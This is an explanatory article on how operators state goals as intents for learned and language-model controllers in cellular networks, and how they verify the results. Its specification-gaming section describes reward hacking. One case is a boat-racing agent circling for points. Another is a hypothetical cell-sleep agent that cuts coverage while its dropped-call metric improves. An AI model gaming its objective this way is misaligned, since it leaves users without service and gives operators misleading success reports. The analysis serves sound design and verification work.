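# How operators specify and verify objectives for autonomous AI controllers in cellular networks

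## How a cellular network is controlled and where learning enters

A cellular network divides its coverage area into cells, each served by a base station that provides the radio signal. The base stations and their software form the radio access network (RAN), which connects phones and other devices to the operator's core network. Operators have always had goals for this equipment, such as few dropped calls, fast downloads or a small electricity bill, but for a long time engineers translated those goals into settings by hand. Operators now increasingly state the goal itself, called an intent, and let software choose the settings. Some of that software is a learned controller, which acquires its rule for choosing actions through training, usually by reinforcement learning, instead of having it written by an engineer. Whether the controller does what the operator meant depends on how the goal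 is conveyed to it and how the outcome is checked.

### What a base station controls

Transmit power determines how far a cell reaches and how much it interferes with its neighbours. Antenna tilt has a similar effect, since pointing the antenna further down pulls the edge of the cell inwards. Handover settings determine when a moving phone switches to the next cell. A phone that switches too late loses its signal, and one that switches too early may not hold the new connection. Within the cell, a scheduler assigns users physical resource blocks (PRBs), the smallest units of radio spectrum and time that a base station allocates. A larger share for one user leaves less for the rest.

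An operator can also put a cell to sleep to save energy. TS 28.310, a specification from the cellular standards body 3GPP, describes the typical case, and iTecSpec's *Specification level requirements* reproduces it. When demand is low, the operator switches off "capacity boosters", cells whose area other cells fully or partly cover, and turns them back on when demand returns. Sleep shuts down the power amplifier, which draws 200 watts on average according to the *SMaRT 5G White Paper* (2023) from ONF, an industry group for open networking. In the paper's worked example, cells sleep for about 1.1 billion hours a year, or about 14 percent of all cell hours, which saves about $22 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

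Operators judge the results by key performance indicators (KPIs), measured quantities such as throughput, delay, dropped calls and energy use. Improving one often worsens another, because all the settings affect the same users and the same spectrum. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. Changing an antenna's tilt changes the area the cell covers, and therefore the load that a load-balancing function measures. When a large cell raises its power to extend coverage, an interference-management function may cut the power of an adjacent cell, which undermines the coverage gain. Two functions can also change the same setting in opposite directions. The cell individual offset is a correction that makes a cell look stronger or weaker when phones compare cells for handover. Load balancing lowers the offset to push users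 out of a crowded cell, a function that guards against early handovers raises it again, and the cycle repeats. Putting a cell to sleep can also cause a conflict, because its neighbours must carry its users with PRBs that they may need themselves.

### From hand tuning to learned functions

Until early 3G, planners chose these settings manually and retuned them occasionally. 4G networks were denser and harder to run, and 3GPP introduced the self-organising network (SON) with them, a layer of automatic functions for configuring, optimising and repairing the network. Each function followed rules and heuristics to do its own job, such as adjusting handovers, spreading load across cells or detecting failed cells. According to Wadud and colleagues, a single vendor implemented all the functions and could therefore list every interaction and settle conflicts at the design stage.

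Researchers then replaced the rules with learned functions, in designs called cognitive autonomous networks. Wadud and colleagues identify two difficulties with this change. The relationship between a function's parameters and its KPI is now learned, so nobody can catalogue the conflicts beforehand. Functions trained separately can also learn behaviour that makes sense for each one alone but works badly in combination.

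O-RAN is the open RAN architecture of the O-RAN Alliance, an industry body of operators and suppliers. Its parts and control software can come from different vendors, and each application may be a black box to the others. Applications do not have to use learning. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds rule-based applications, machine-learning applications and a newer group that uses language models to interpret intents and call tools.

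### The O-RAN control layers

The O-RAN Architecture Description, an O-RAN Alliance specification republished by the European standards body ETSI (2026), separates control by speed. The slowest loops take a second or more and run in the non-real-time RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC), a platform inside the operator's management system that hosts applications called rApps. The near-real-time RIC hosts xApps, which act within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Faster decisions, such as scheduling PRBs, stay in the base station. Researchers have proposed dApps, small control applications inside the base station that would act in under 10 milliseconds, but Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* that current O-RAN specifications do not yet treat them as a standard layer.

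Stability requires that, for any one task, the slower loop take significantly longer than the faster one. Otherwise the upper layer would be correcting a situation that the lower layer was still changing.

Three interfaces connect the layers. A1 carries guidance from the slower RIC to the faster one, E2 carries measurements and commands between the faster RIC and the base stations, and O1 carries management data and configuration.

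An rApp reads the traffic counters received over O1 and detects that load in one district has fallen. It then creates an A1 policy, which ETSI's *A1 interface* (2025) describes as a formal statement of a goal that leaves open how to reach it. The policy has a scope, here a list of cells, and one or more statements about objectives or the use of resources. ETSI has standard formats for several purposes, including load balancing and energy saving. The energy-saving format lets the rApp name cells that must stay on and specify whether they must keep full coverage or may lose some.

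The A1 policy then reaches the near-real-time RIC. In the open-source version from the O-RAN Software Community (O-RAN SC), the A1 Mediator checks the message against a schema and passes it to the xApps registered for that policy type. An energy-saving xApp then monitors PRB use over E2 and, based on its measurements, sends a command over E2 to turn a cell off, as Accelleran's developer guide *Energy Saving* describes. The base station shuts down the amplifier, and phones in that cell have to connect to another one.

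Over A1, the rApp can find out whether the A1 policy is in force. ETSI leaves out any report of whether the policy achieved its goal, so the non-real-time RIC has to estimate that from O1 data. "Enforced" therefore means only that the lower controller is applying the instruction, whether or not energy use has fallen or users have suffered.

The design limits the damage from a failed controller. A1 policies are temporary and are lost when the near-real-time RIC restarts. If that RIC fails, the base station must still be able to provide service, though it may lose some optimisation.

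### Reinforcement learning, with a sleeping cell

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. An agent that decides once a minute whether a particular cell sleeps would, at that pace, run as an rApp.

The **state** is the situation at the moment of decision: PRB use in the cell and its neighbours, the number of connected phones, the hour. The **action** is to sleep or to stay on. The **reward** is a number that scores the outcome of the action. The reward function, the formula behind that number, might here be

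r = E − w × U

where E is the energy saved in that minute in watt-hours, U is the number of users whose throughput falls below a target, and w is a weight that the developer chooses. A 200-watt amplifier that stays off for a minute saves about 3.3 watt-hours. With w = 1, sleeping scores +1.3 if two users suffer and −1.7 if five do, while staying on with everyone well served scores 0. With w = 0.5, sleeping pays even when five users suffer. The choice of w is thus a judgement about how much bad service a watt-hour is worth, whether or not the developer thinks of it that way.

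The **policy**, written π, is the agent's rule for going from state to action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum of rewards over time with later ones counting for less:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E[…] denotes an average over the chance events in the network, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten minutes away counts for about 35 percent of an immediate one. The sum includes later rewards because a decision to sleep moves users to other cells and changes the state in which the agent must choose next.

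One of the simplest training methods, Q-learning, keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate a little towards what has just happened:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate. Suppose the table gives 10 for sleeping in the present state, the agent sleeps and receives 3.3, and the best estimate in the next state is 12. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the evidence from this step is 3.3 + 10.8 = 14.1, and the estimate rises from 10 to 10.41. After many such steps the agent picks whichever action has the higher estimate.

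Real networks have far too many states for a table, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead, which can generalise to situations it has not met. Lu and colleagues point out that Q-learning with a table converges if the agent explores enough and the learning rate falls suitably, whereas the neural version can become unstable or diverge and generally has no such guarantee. They also note that measurements reach a RIC late and in aggregate, so the agent acts on incomplete information about the state. Another obstacle they list is that free exploration on a live network could disrupt service. Researchers therefore typically train the agent in a simulator or emulator, but a policy that did well there can lose much of its performance where real traffic and radio conditions differ.

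The word "policy" has two meanings here. A learned policy is a function inside one controller, usually stored as the weights of a neural network, and nobody can tell its purpose by reading the weights. An A1 policy is a short structured message from one controller to another, which an engineer can read, change or delete. An xApp that runs a learned policy can also receive A1 policies, but they do not change its weights. Unless the developer trained the xApp with varying energy targets as an input or wrote code to act on them, a new target will pass the schema check without changing the xApp's choices.

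### Specification gaming

An agent pursues the reward function as written, which may not fully capture what its author wanted. Scoring well on the written objective while missing the author's intent is called specification gaming, or reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from across machine learning. In a well-known case, researchers rewarded an agent for scoring points in a boat-racing game. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared, and it averaged 20 percent more points than human players without finishing the race.

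Dharna and colleagues divide such cases into flawed rewards and environments with too few constraints, though the boundary is fuzzy. The sleeping cell could involve either. A reward that penalises dropped calls instead of slow service would be flawed, because a phone without coverage cannot start a call and so cannot drop one. An agent could switch off the only cell on a stretch of road and save energy while its dropped-call figure improved. Even with a sensible reward, the environment would have too few constraints if the simulator handed every displaced user to a neighbouring cell, however far away. Sleep would then look harmless during training, and the agent would learn to use it freely.

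A training failure differs from specification gaming in the reward the agent earns. An agent whose learning diverged, or whose policy does not transfer from the simulator, earns a poor reward by its own formula, and more data or a better algorithm may help. An agent that games its specification earns a high reward but misses the goal, so better optimisation of the same formula can make the result worse. The simulator example shows that the two can overlap, because a policy that exploited a gap in the simulator may earn a poor reward once it runs outside it.

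Specification gaming can happen when every component is genuine and every measurement is correct, whereas an attack needs an adversary. Mayhoub and colleagues list malicious applications, data poisoning and unauthorised control actions among the security threats to O-RAN. An attacker who falsified load reports could leave the same stretch of road without coverage, but the remedy would be authentication and access control.

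### From goal to measured result

When an operator wants to cut energy use at night without harming customers, it states that goal as an intent, a developer turns the intent into a reward, training uses the reward to produce a policy that chooses actions, and counters measure the results. Each step can introduce an error. The operator may leave a condition out of the intent because it seemed too obvious to state, such as coverage on a quiet road. The developer may reward something easy to count, such as fewer dropped calls, instead of the service that the intent asked for. Training may produce a policy that scores badly, or one that scores well in a way nobody intended. Once the policy acts, another controller may undo the change, or the counters may miss the harm because a phone with no signal sends no reports.

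## How operators write goals as intents

An operator might want to use less energy in one district at night without slowing the hospital's connection there. An engineer would understand this goal, but control software needs it expressed as named quantities, limits, places and times. Standards bodies have defined formats for supplying these details. If the operator leaves a field empty, the software or its vendor interprets that part of the goal.

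### Intents, policies and configurations

In *Intent-Based Networking* (RFC 9315), Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues (2022) define an intent as a set of operational goals and outcomes, stated without the means of achieving them. The document records the consensus of an Internet Research Task Force research group and is not a standard. Clemm and colleagues wrote it because the industry was using the word "intent" loosely, sometimes as a new label for an old interface.

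A configuration sets up a particular device or service, for example by assigning an address to one interface or creating a tunnel from A to B over a named path. A policy is a rule that triggers an action when an event occurs and certain conditions hold. An intent specifies only the desired result, such as maximising the use of the network, even if delay and loss increase, unless service levels have deteriorated by 20 percent or more from their historical mean.

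"Switch off cell 14" is a configuration, and "switch off cell 14 when its PRB use falls below 10 percent" is a policy. "Keep the district's energy use below 110 kilowatt-hours tonight" is an intent. If a neighboring cell fails, the policy still switches off cell 14, because the rule doesn't include the operator's goal. Software that has the intent can leave the cell on and save the energy elsewhere. It can also save energy in ways no engineer would have written into a rule.

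By this definition, an A1 policy is closer to an intent than to a policy. A learned policy is neither, though an operator may use one to carry out an intent.

### The parts of a formal intent

3GPP published a study of intents for mobile networks in September 2020 and the first version of its specification, TS 28.312, in June 2022 (Xu and Scott, 2024, *3GPP SA5 intent-driven management for mobile network*). Version 19.5.0, from April 2026, is available as ETSI's *Management and orchestration; Intent driven management services for mobile networks*.

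The 3GPP specification requires an intent to be unambiguous to a machine and measurable from network data. Clemm and colleagues are less strict about wording. They accept as an intent a request for extra measurements whenever delay fluctuates significantly, even though the request doesn't define "significantly", and they expect the user and the system to refine such requests together.

3GPP calls the party that issues an intent the "consumer" and the system that carries it out the "producer". TM Forum, an industry association for telecoms operators and suppliers, uses the clearer names "owner" and "handler". The handler may use fixed rules, control loops, machine learning or a mixture, and 3GPP deliberately does not standardize its inner workings.

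A 3GPP intent contains one or more expectations. Each expectation has an object, such as a radio network or a service, and one or more **targets** for it. A target consists of a name, a condition and a value, such as "user throughput", "is greater than" and "2 Mbps". An expectation can also have **contexts**, which say when or where the targets apply. A context has the same three parts as a target, so the format has to distinguish them. ETSI gives the example of an operator who wants fewer than 2 percent of radio links to fail when load is above 50 percent. If the load condition weren't marked as a context, the handler could treat it as a second target and try to push the load above 50 percent.

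TM Forum's model also builds intents from expectations. An example in TM Forum's *Intent in Modeling and Interface* (2022) is a request for a core network function and a slice, which is a share of the network run as if it were a separate network with its own service targets. The request sets minimums of 1,000 subscribers and 99.9 percent availability. Its terms for metrics, slices, time and geography come from different organisations' vocabularies, so the owner and the handler need to share those vocabularies as well as the format. TM Forum dates version 3.6.0 of the model to July 2024, and the 2026 edition of the 3GPP specification still cites that version.

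Systems exchange these intents through an interface called TMF921. Version 5.0.0 came out as a beta in October 2024. According to TM Forum's *TMF921 Intent Management API User Guide v5.0.0* (2024), the owner uses the interface to set an intent, the handler uses it to report back, and the two can negotiate over the intent.

### One intent for a district at night

Suppose the district has 40 cells, which together use 120 kilowatt-hours (kWh) between 01:00 and 05:00 when all of them are on. The operator wants to bring that below 110. The hospital has its own slice, and the radio network has to keep that slice's delay below 10 milliseconds. In 3GPP's format, with invented figures, the intent looks like this:

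| Field | Energy expectation | Hospital expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Radio network | Radio service |
| Area | District boundary, as a polygon | The same polygon |
| Users | No restriction | Devices on the hospital's slice |
| Target | Energy consumption is less than 110 kWh | Delay is less than 10 ms, downlink and uplink |
| Time | 01:00 to 05:00, daily | No restriction |
| Preference weight | 4 | 6 |

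The operator also gives the whole intent a priority of 10 and asks for reports on fulfilment and on conflicts.

ETSI's energy-saving use case suggests pairing an energy target with a service target such as throughput or delay. Pairing energy with delay requires two expectations, because 3GPP formally lists an energy target under radio networks and delay targets under radio services, and neither list includes both.

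A context attached to the whole intent applies to everything inside it. If the operator had put "01:00 to 05:00" there, the hospital's delay target would have applied only during those hours.

### What the intent leaves open

The table doesn't give a measurement period. 3GPP has a field for the observation period, after which the handler updates its report. If the owner leaves the field empty, the handler chooses a value. If it chose 15 minutes and compared the energy used in that time with the target, the network would pass without saving anything, because the district uses about 7.5 kWh in 15 minutes with every cell on. For the hospital, a long period could hide delays. If delay stood at 40 ms for 15 minutes and at 7 ms for the rest of the night, the four-hour average would be about 9.1 ms, and the report would show no problem.

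It is also unclear which users count. The hospital expectation covers devices on the hospital's slice, but not a doctor's personal phone. It does not specify how many devices the slice must serve, although 3GPP has a target for that. Without that target, a handler could keep delay low by turning devices away. Some of 3GPP's own targets do not count users. Its use case for radio performance describes a limit on the percentage of users with low throughput, but the formal definition of the uplink target counts cells with low throughput, so a cell with two users weighs as much as one with two hundred.

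The polygon's boundary creates another gap, because a handler could move users onto cells just outside the district, where their energy use no longer counts.

The intent doesn't mention coverage. 3GPP offers a feature for such omissions, called implicit intent. The handler uses past intents and the state of the network to infer what else the owner probably wanted, then reports it so that the owner can add it. The ETSI example is a request to save energy at base stations that omits coverage and the number of users. Supporting this feature is optional, and it stays off unless the owner turns it on.

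Adding a coverage target by hand only partly solves the problem, because 3GPP's target limits the share of cells with a weak signal. If the operator sets the limit at less than 5 percent, one of the district's 40 cells may still have a weak signal, and that could be the only cell covering a stretch of road.

Emergency calls are even harder to include, because 3GPP's lists for radio networks and radio services contain no target for them. Operators generally have a legal duty to carry these calls regardless of what the intent contains. The specification requires the handler to look for conflicts between an intent and outside requirements, but the handler can check only the requirements it has been given.

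### From request to withdrawal

The operator can test the intent before committing to it, without changing the live network. In a feasibility check, the handler reports whether it could do what the intent requires. In an exploration, it simulates the network and returns the best values it could achieve. For an energy-saving intent, it might return two combinations of values, one with lower energy use and one with higher throughput.

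TM Forum's *IG1253C Intent Life Cycle Management and Interface v1.1.0* makes only the basic procedures mandatory, because the more elaborate exchanges require a handler to predict the results of its actions, which not every handler can do.

When the operator submits the intent for fulfilment, the handler creates a record of it, marks it "acknowledged" and checks whether it is feasible. If it is, the intent becomes "compliant", meaning the handler has accepted it but the network may not yet have changed. If it isn't, the handler marks the intent as failed and gives a reason. The ETSI format has only two reason codes, an invalid expression and a conflict. The handler can also list the targets it cannot meet, but this is optional, so an operator may learn that the intent failed without learning whether the energy limit or the delay limit caused the failure.

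The handler then acts, for example by putting cells to sleep. Once it assesses that the network meets the requirements, it marks the intent "fulfilled". If the network is later observed to fall short, the status changes to "degraded", and it can return to "fulfilled" if the handler fixes the problem. The operator can suspend the intent, for example on the night of a festival. The handler can also suspend it, for example when resources run short or another intent conflicts with it.

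The fulfilment report includes a status for the whole intent, each expectation and each target. This gives the operator more information than A1 feedback, which shows only whether an instruction is in force. The handler assigns these statuses itself, and ETSI notes that the owner may judge the outcome differently. The owner needs evidence to do so, but the report doesn't have to include the measured values or the list of cells the handler changed, and the list's format is up to the vendor. An operator that doesn't require these fields may receive only the handler's own assessment.

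When the operator withdraws an intent, the handler automatically deletes the associated reports, so the operator needs its own copies to investigate poor network performance afterwards.

### Priorities, utility functions and penalties

The handler may find that no choice of sleeping cells meets both targets. 3GPP lets the owner specify which matters more. The owner can list expectations in order of importance, give each one a preference weight from 0 to 10, and give each whole intent a priority from 1 to 100, where 1 is the highest.

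The default values can mislead operators. An expectation without a weight gets 0, which the specification treats as optional. An operator who put the hospital first but left the weights unset would mark its delay target as both most important and optional. An intent without a priority gets 1, the top priority, so an operator who never fills in the field gives every intent top priority. Priorities rank only intents from the same owner. If the hospital and a stadium each submit an intent with priority 1, which one takes precedence depends on how the handler is implemented.

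An order of importance does not show how much of one thing is worth giving up for another. For that, 3GPP has **utility functions**, formulas that turn the network's performance into a score from 0 to 100. Suppose ten sleeping cells would bring the district to 112 kWh with a hospital delay of 9 ms, and fifteen would bring it to 108 kWh with a delay of 12 ms. Each option meets one target and misses the other. A simple utility function is

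U = 0.4 × S_energy + 0.6 × S_delay

where each S is 100 if the network meets the target and loses 10 points for every kilowatt-hour or millisecond above it. Ten sleeping cells score 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 100 = 92, and fifteen score 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 80 = 88. The handler would choose ten, and the hospital would keep its target.

If the delay score lost only 5 points per millisecond, fifteen sleeping cells would score 94 and win, with the weights unchanged. The shape of the formula can matter as much as the weights, and the operator may not control it. The specification allows owners to define their own functions, but in its data format they select a function from the handler's list and fill in the parameters. The vendor describes each function in free text. Two vendors' handlers could therefore treat the hospital differently even with the same weights.

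*Creating autonomous networks with intent-based closed loops* (Niemöller, Szabó and colleagues, 2022) describes a proof of concept built by Ericsson, a network equipment maker, that uses penalties instead. Each intent comes with a formula for the penalty for not fulfilling it. The system predicts how a proposed action would affect every intent and approves the action only if the predicted total penalty does not rise.

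In one example, an intent requires a video service to achieve a quality score above 4.0 out of 5 for 80 percent of its users, with a penalty of 10 if it is missed. Another requires packet loss under 0.1 percent and delay under 50 ms for 99 percent of devices on a low-latency service, with a penalty of 1. When the low-latency service starts, it takes capacity from the video users, whose quality falls below the target, and the total penalty rises from 0 to 10. The system then evaluates giving video traffic higher priority. It predicts that the low-latency service would miss its packet-loss target but the total penalty would fall to 1, so it approves the change.

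The result depends on the form of the penalty. In the simplest version, an intent incurs a fixed penalty as soon as the network misses any of its requirements. After the change, the low-latency service could get much worse without increasing the penalty. Niemöller and colleagues also describe a version in which the penalty grows with the size of the shortfall, which removes this problem. Because the system adds penalties together, missing eleven intents with a penalty of 1 each counts as worse than missing one with a penalty of 10, even if that one belongs to a hospital. Choosing penalties takes the same kind of judgement as choosing the weight w in the sleeping cell's reward, but the operator writes the penalties in the intent, where other people can read them.

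### Dividing an intent between parts of the network

The hospital's service level agreement (SLA), the set of service targets the operator has promised, might guarantee a delay of 20 ms from a device to the hospital's own server, but the contract is unlikely to mention the radio network. The path includes the radio network, the links behind it and the core network, and each part may have its own handler. A handler that receives the 20 ms intent therefore has to write new intents for the handlers below it.

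3GPP describes a chain from customer to service provider to network operator to equipment supplier, in which each party can be the intent handler for the one above and the intent owner for the one below. ETSI's examples show how the wording changes along the chain. A customer asks for a communication service for a group of vehicles at a certain time. A service provider asks for a network that can support 500 vehicles at once on a particular highway. An operator asks for specified coverage and throughput in a certain area, without mentioning vehicles.

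Niemöller and colleagues describe a similar division by type of decision. A business intent might specify a cost-efficient video service for "silver-level" customers. A business handler translates the customer group into places where the service must be available, and the service level into goals for video quality. A service handler selects which network functions to run in which locations and sets bandwidth and delay goals for each. In an O-RAN network, the radio part could be passed down as an A1 policy.

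The hospital's 20 ms limit might be split into 10 ms for the radio network, 6 ms for the links and 4 ms for the core. If each part stays within its share for every packet, the whole path stays within 20 ms. But if each handler only has to keep 99 percent of packets within its share, the guarantee for the whole path drops to 97 percent, because different packets can be late in different parts. All three handlers could then correctly report success while the operator broke an SLA that required 99 percent. The operator would have to set stricter targets for the parts or measure the delay from end to end.

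### Verifying the intent

Checking settings and checking results are separate tasks, because a base station can have exactly the settings that a handler chose while the hospital still waits too long for its data. ITU-T's *Intent-based network management and orchestration for network slicing in IMT-2020 networks* (Recommendation Y.3161, 2023) lists configuration verification and intent verification as separate requirements for managing slices. It also includes a method for intent-based verification and another for feasibility checks.

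Clemm and colleagues describe the second task as continuously comparing the network's behaviour with the recorded intent. One reason to keep comparing is intent drift, their term for a network gradually ceasing to satisfy an intent it once met. A later change at a lower level can cause this by accident. For instance, an engineer who retuned the antennas near the hospital could increase its delay without changing the intent or knowing it existed.

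Intent-based control can be described as two loops. In the inner loop, the system measures the network, compares the result with the intent and corrects any difference without human involvement. The outer loop includes the operator, who reads the reports and may change the intent. Only the outer loop can correct an intent that was wrong from the start. If the operator forgot to mention coverage on a quiet road, the inner loop has no coverage target to check and will keep the cell serving that road in sleep mode for as long as the energy target requires.

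An automated system may misread an ambiguous intent and apply the mistake across the network before anyone has seen a report. Recommended safeguards therefore do not depend on the intent being right. They include automatic detection of harmful behaviour and a way to return to an earlier safe state.

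## Translating plain-language intents with language models

In *Generative AI for Next-Generation Intent-Based Networking in 6G*, Mekrache (2026) argues that non-experts find the rigid formats of formal intents hard to use. Researchers therefore use large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, to turn an operator's sentence into a structured policy. A model can produce an incomplete policy, which ordinary software can detect, or a complete policy for the wrong goal, which is much harder to notice.

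### From a sentence to a share of spectrum

*ORION* (Machado, Bruno and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that covers every step from a plain-language sentence to the base station. One of the 100 test sentences requests a slice for video journalists sending live footage from a downtown area. It specifies up to 40 devices, "downstream rates of 120 Mbps per device" and a delay limit of 15 ms.

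The language model runs in the operator's management system. It receives the sentence, eight rules for filling in fields, and a description of a function it can call to reserve a slice. It outputs a call to that function, with the figures from the sentence in named fields. The rules forbid invented values, so any optional field the sentence doesn't cover stays empty. Ordinary code then compares the call with a schema, which lists the required fields, their types and their allowed ranges. If the call passes, a mock booking service checks that it has room for another session. The model then runs again to label the slice as one of three types: high throughput, low delay with high reliability, or large numbers of simple devices.

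The remaining steps don't use a language model. An rApp writes an A1 policy, using standard values for the empty fields, and an xApp converts the requested throughput into a share of the cell's PRBs:

PRB share = requested throughput ÷ maximum cell capacity × 100, rounded up

In a cell that can carry 600 Mbps, a request for 120 Mbps gets a quota of 20 percent of the physical resource blocks (PRBs). The xApp sends this quota over E2 to an emulated base station, which rejects it if the slices' combined quotas exceed the cell's capacity. The formula ignores signal quality, although a device with a weak signal gets less data through each PRB, so a user at the edge of the cell could have the full quota and still get less than 120 Mbps.

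The journalists' sentence also seems to contain a mistake, although telecoms experts had audited all 100 sentences for ambiguity and feasibility. It uses "downstream", which normally means towards the device, but people who transmit footage need upload capacity. A faithful translation would pass the schema check and have the right slice label, but it would reserve capacity in the wrong direction.

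Machado and colleagues ran eight models from 2025 on these sentences. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 each produced a policy for all 100, GPT-5 Nano for 97, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 17, and two open-weight Qwen3 models for 8 and 3. The models with low scores mainly failed to use the tool. The Qwen3 models, for example, usually wrote a text answer without calling it. These failures are visible, and no policy reaches the network.

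Creating a policy doesn't guarantee that it is correct. Machado and colleagues scored only the slice type against a reference answer, and Opus 4.5 got it right for 99 sentences and GPT-5 for 96. For the other fields, another language model graded each response from 0 to 1. GPT-5 averaged only 0.75, partly because it placed general delay limits ambiguously among separate fields for upload and download. The grades also have problems, since the Qwen3 model that created 3 policies averaged 0.79. Its text answers contained plausible values that never reached the booking tool.

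### A traffic-control xApp and its checks

*An LLM-Driven Traffic-Control xApp for Dynamic 5G RAN Intents* (Triolo, Valcarenghi and Paolini, 2026) uses a language model for a later part of the translation. The intents are already structured as limits on delay, packet loss and throughput, with a label for the top priority in some tests, and the model has to work out which traffic controls will meet those limits.

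The xApp gives the model the current intent and configuration, along with the latest E2 measurements. The model can keep that configuration or propose a new one as an ordered list of components with their parameters. One component sorts packets into queues, another caps a queue's data rate, and a third, called CoDel, drops packets when they keep waiting longer than a target time.

Ordinary code checks the proposal before anything reaches the base station. It compares the proposal with a schema and removes any component that isn't on a list of permitted operations. It then clips each number to a safe range. CoDel's target, for example, must lie between 5 and 100 ms, so a proposed 400 ms becomes 100 ms. If the configuration is invalid, the code loads a default one.

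These checks do more to protect the network than to ensure that the operator's intent is carried out. If a model outputs 400 ms, it may have misinterpreted the goal, and clipping the value to 100 ms lets the rest of the plan go ahead. Falling back to the default configuration applies the same settings whatever the operator asked for.

Triolo and colleagues tested the xApp on one device with an emulated radio link. A 1 Mbps stream of small packets, representing a call or a game, competed with six large downloads. During each 160-second run, the intent changed from favouring throughput to favouring reliability and back. The main measure was the intent satisfaction ratio, the share of 5-second windows in which the network met every limit in the current intent. Over ten runs, the xApp using Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, averaged 0.91, compared with 0.52 for a fixed configuration. In the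 reliability phase, the xApp mostly stayed between 0.8 and 1.0, while the fixed configuration stayed around 0.2.

In another test, the intent stayed the same but the link's capacity fell from about 24 to 11.5 Mbps. The model capped the downloads at about 11 Mbps, which left room for the small packets. The ratio averaged 0.88 while capacity was low, compared with roughly 0.35 to 0.45 for the fixed configuration.

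The fixed configuration can't respond to a new intent, so the comparison shows the value of adapting but not of using a language model to do it. With only two kinds of intent, an engineer could have prepared a configuration for each. Triolo and colleagues argue that preparing configurations this way becomes impractical as the combinations of limits and priorities multiply. They tried five more intents with new limits, and the ratio reached 0.9 for some but varied between intents and between runs.

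The main test was also repeated with two other small models. Between 98.6 and 100 percent of each model's policies passed validation, but the three models' average satisfaction ratios were 0.91, 0.83 and 0.82. Some of the missed windows came just after a change, while old packets drained from the queues, so not every miss indicates a bad choice. Even so, the validation rate gives almost no information about how often the network met the intent.

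### Where to place the model

The xApp's model took 1.47 seconds on average to reach a decision, which exceeds the near-real-time RIC's one-second limit. The xApp therefore runs the model in the background, and traffic continues under the old configuration until the new one is ready. Installing the new configuration took 1.22 milliseconds.

*Intent Interpretation at RIC Timescales* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much interpretation delay matters. It compared language models, which write a policy piece by piece, with decision models, which select each field from a list of allowed values and attach a probability to it. On a working A1 and E2 path, median interpretation time ranged from 0.286 to 2.35 seconds depending on the model, while sending the messages took under 25 milliseconds.

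Delaying correct policies by 5 seconds instead of 0.1 had a small effect on users in Li and colleagues' simulated network of 21 cells. Missed service targets rose by 3.93 percentage points among the affected users, and the simulation didn't show that slower models generally led to worse results. Heavy use caused a clearer problem, because two of the seven models couldn't keep up with two intents per second. The slowest 5 percent of requests waited at least 20 seconds with one of these models and 34 seconds with the other.

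Li and colleagues also called the model every second to set priorities for each cell, but this didn't measurably reduce missed targets compared with interpreting each intent once and leaving a conventional xApp to make the adjustments. Their results support calling the model only when the intent changes, and the slower RIC has time for that.

*Advanced AI Service Provisioning in O-RAN through LLM Engine Integration* (Hashemi Natanzi, Gajjar and colleagues, 2026) removes the language model from the control loop. In the demonstration, the operator's intent was "predict congestion and reserve 20% PRBs for edge users". The language model specified what data to collect, a separate system trained a small classifier on that data, and the language model filled in an already verified xApp template. The language model's part took 384 milliseconds, and the classifier makes a prediction in less than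 a millisecond.

The classifier was 97.7 percent accurate, compared with 84 percent for a simple threshold rule. However, a cell was labeled congested in the training data whenever its PRB use exceeded 80 percent, so the accuracy figure measures agreement with that definition, not whether users at the edge of the cell got better service.

*IntAgent*, by Soliman, Refaey and colleagues (2026), connects a language model to the core network. The model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, runs separately but uses tools built into the core network function that collects and analyses network data. The model plans a series of steps and calls a tool for each. In one of two demonstrations, the operator asked for a 20 percent higher data rate on a streaming slice from 4:27 to 4:30 PM on weekdays. The agent scheduled the change and applied it on time.

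The agent changed the maximum bit rate. Raising this limit speeds up a video only if the radio cell has spare capacity, so the agent could make the change correctly without improving the video for viewers. Soliman and colleagues don't report accuracy or failure rates, but they write that the model regularly hallucinated (produced false statements) and took many unnecessary steps even for simple requests.

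A language model can also write the controller itself. Li and colleagues describe ALLSTaR, a system that generates scheduler code from an intent and runs it in the base station as a dApp. The code has to finish within 400 microseconds, which is too fast for a language model, so the model writes the code beforehand. Because the intent becomes a rule in a program instead of a training target, there is in principle no need for a hand-written reward function. Engineers can read and test the rule, but they still have to decide whether it shares the PRBs as the operator meant.

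### Valid policies with the wrong meaning

A schema can't catch a wrong choice among valid values. If an operator wants emergency video to have priority in the busiest part of the network, the schema accepts both "north cluster" and "stadium cluster", even though only one of them is the busiest.

Li and colleagues built a benchmark that scores meaning separately from format. For each case, they chose the correct policy first, then had a language model write a request to match it. In half the cases, the request didn't name the target area. The model under test had to identify it from a table of measurements, for example by finding the most heavily loaded cell, and then choose among four areas. Some tables contained contradictory readings for the same cell, along with a rule for which reading to trust.

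The table below shows how often five of the seven models chose the right area from measurements of 57 cells, and how often they answered in time for the near-real-time RIC across all test conditions.

| Model | Right area, clean data | Right area, contradictory data | Within 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev-1.13.0 (decision model) | 90.7% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 96.0% | 66.7% | 97.5% |
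| GLM-5.3-Flash | 96.7% | 85.3% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 88.0% | 62.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-JSON | 28.7% | 30.0% | 100% |

On clean data, every policy from every model passed the schema check, including those from the smallest language model, Qwen3.5-4B-JSON, which found the right area only slightly more often than the 25 percent expected from guessing among four. With contradictory data, the model that most often found the right area was usually too slow for the faster RIC.

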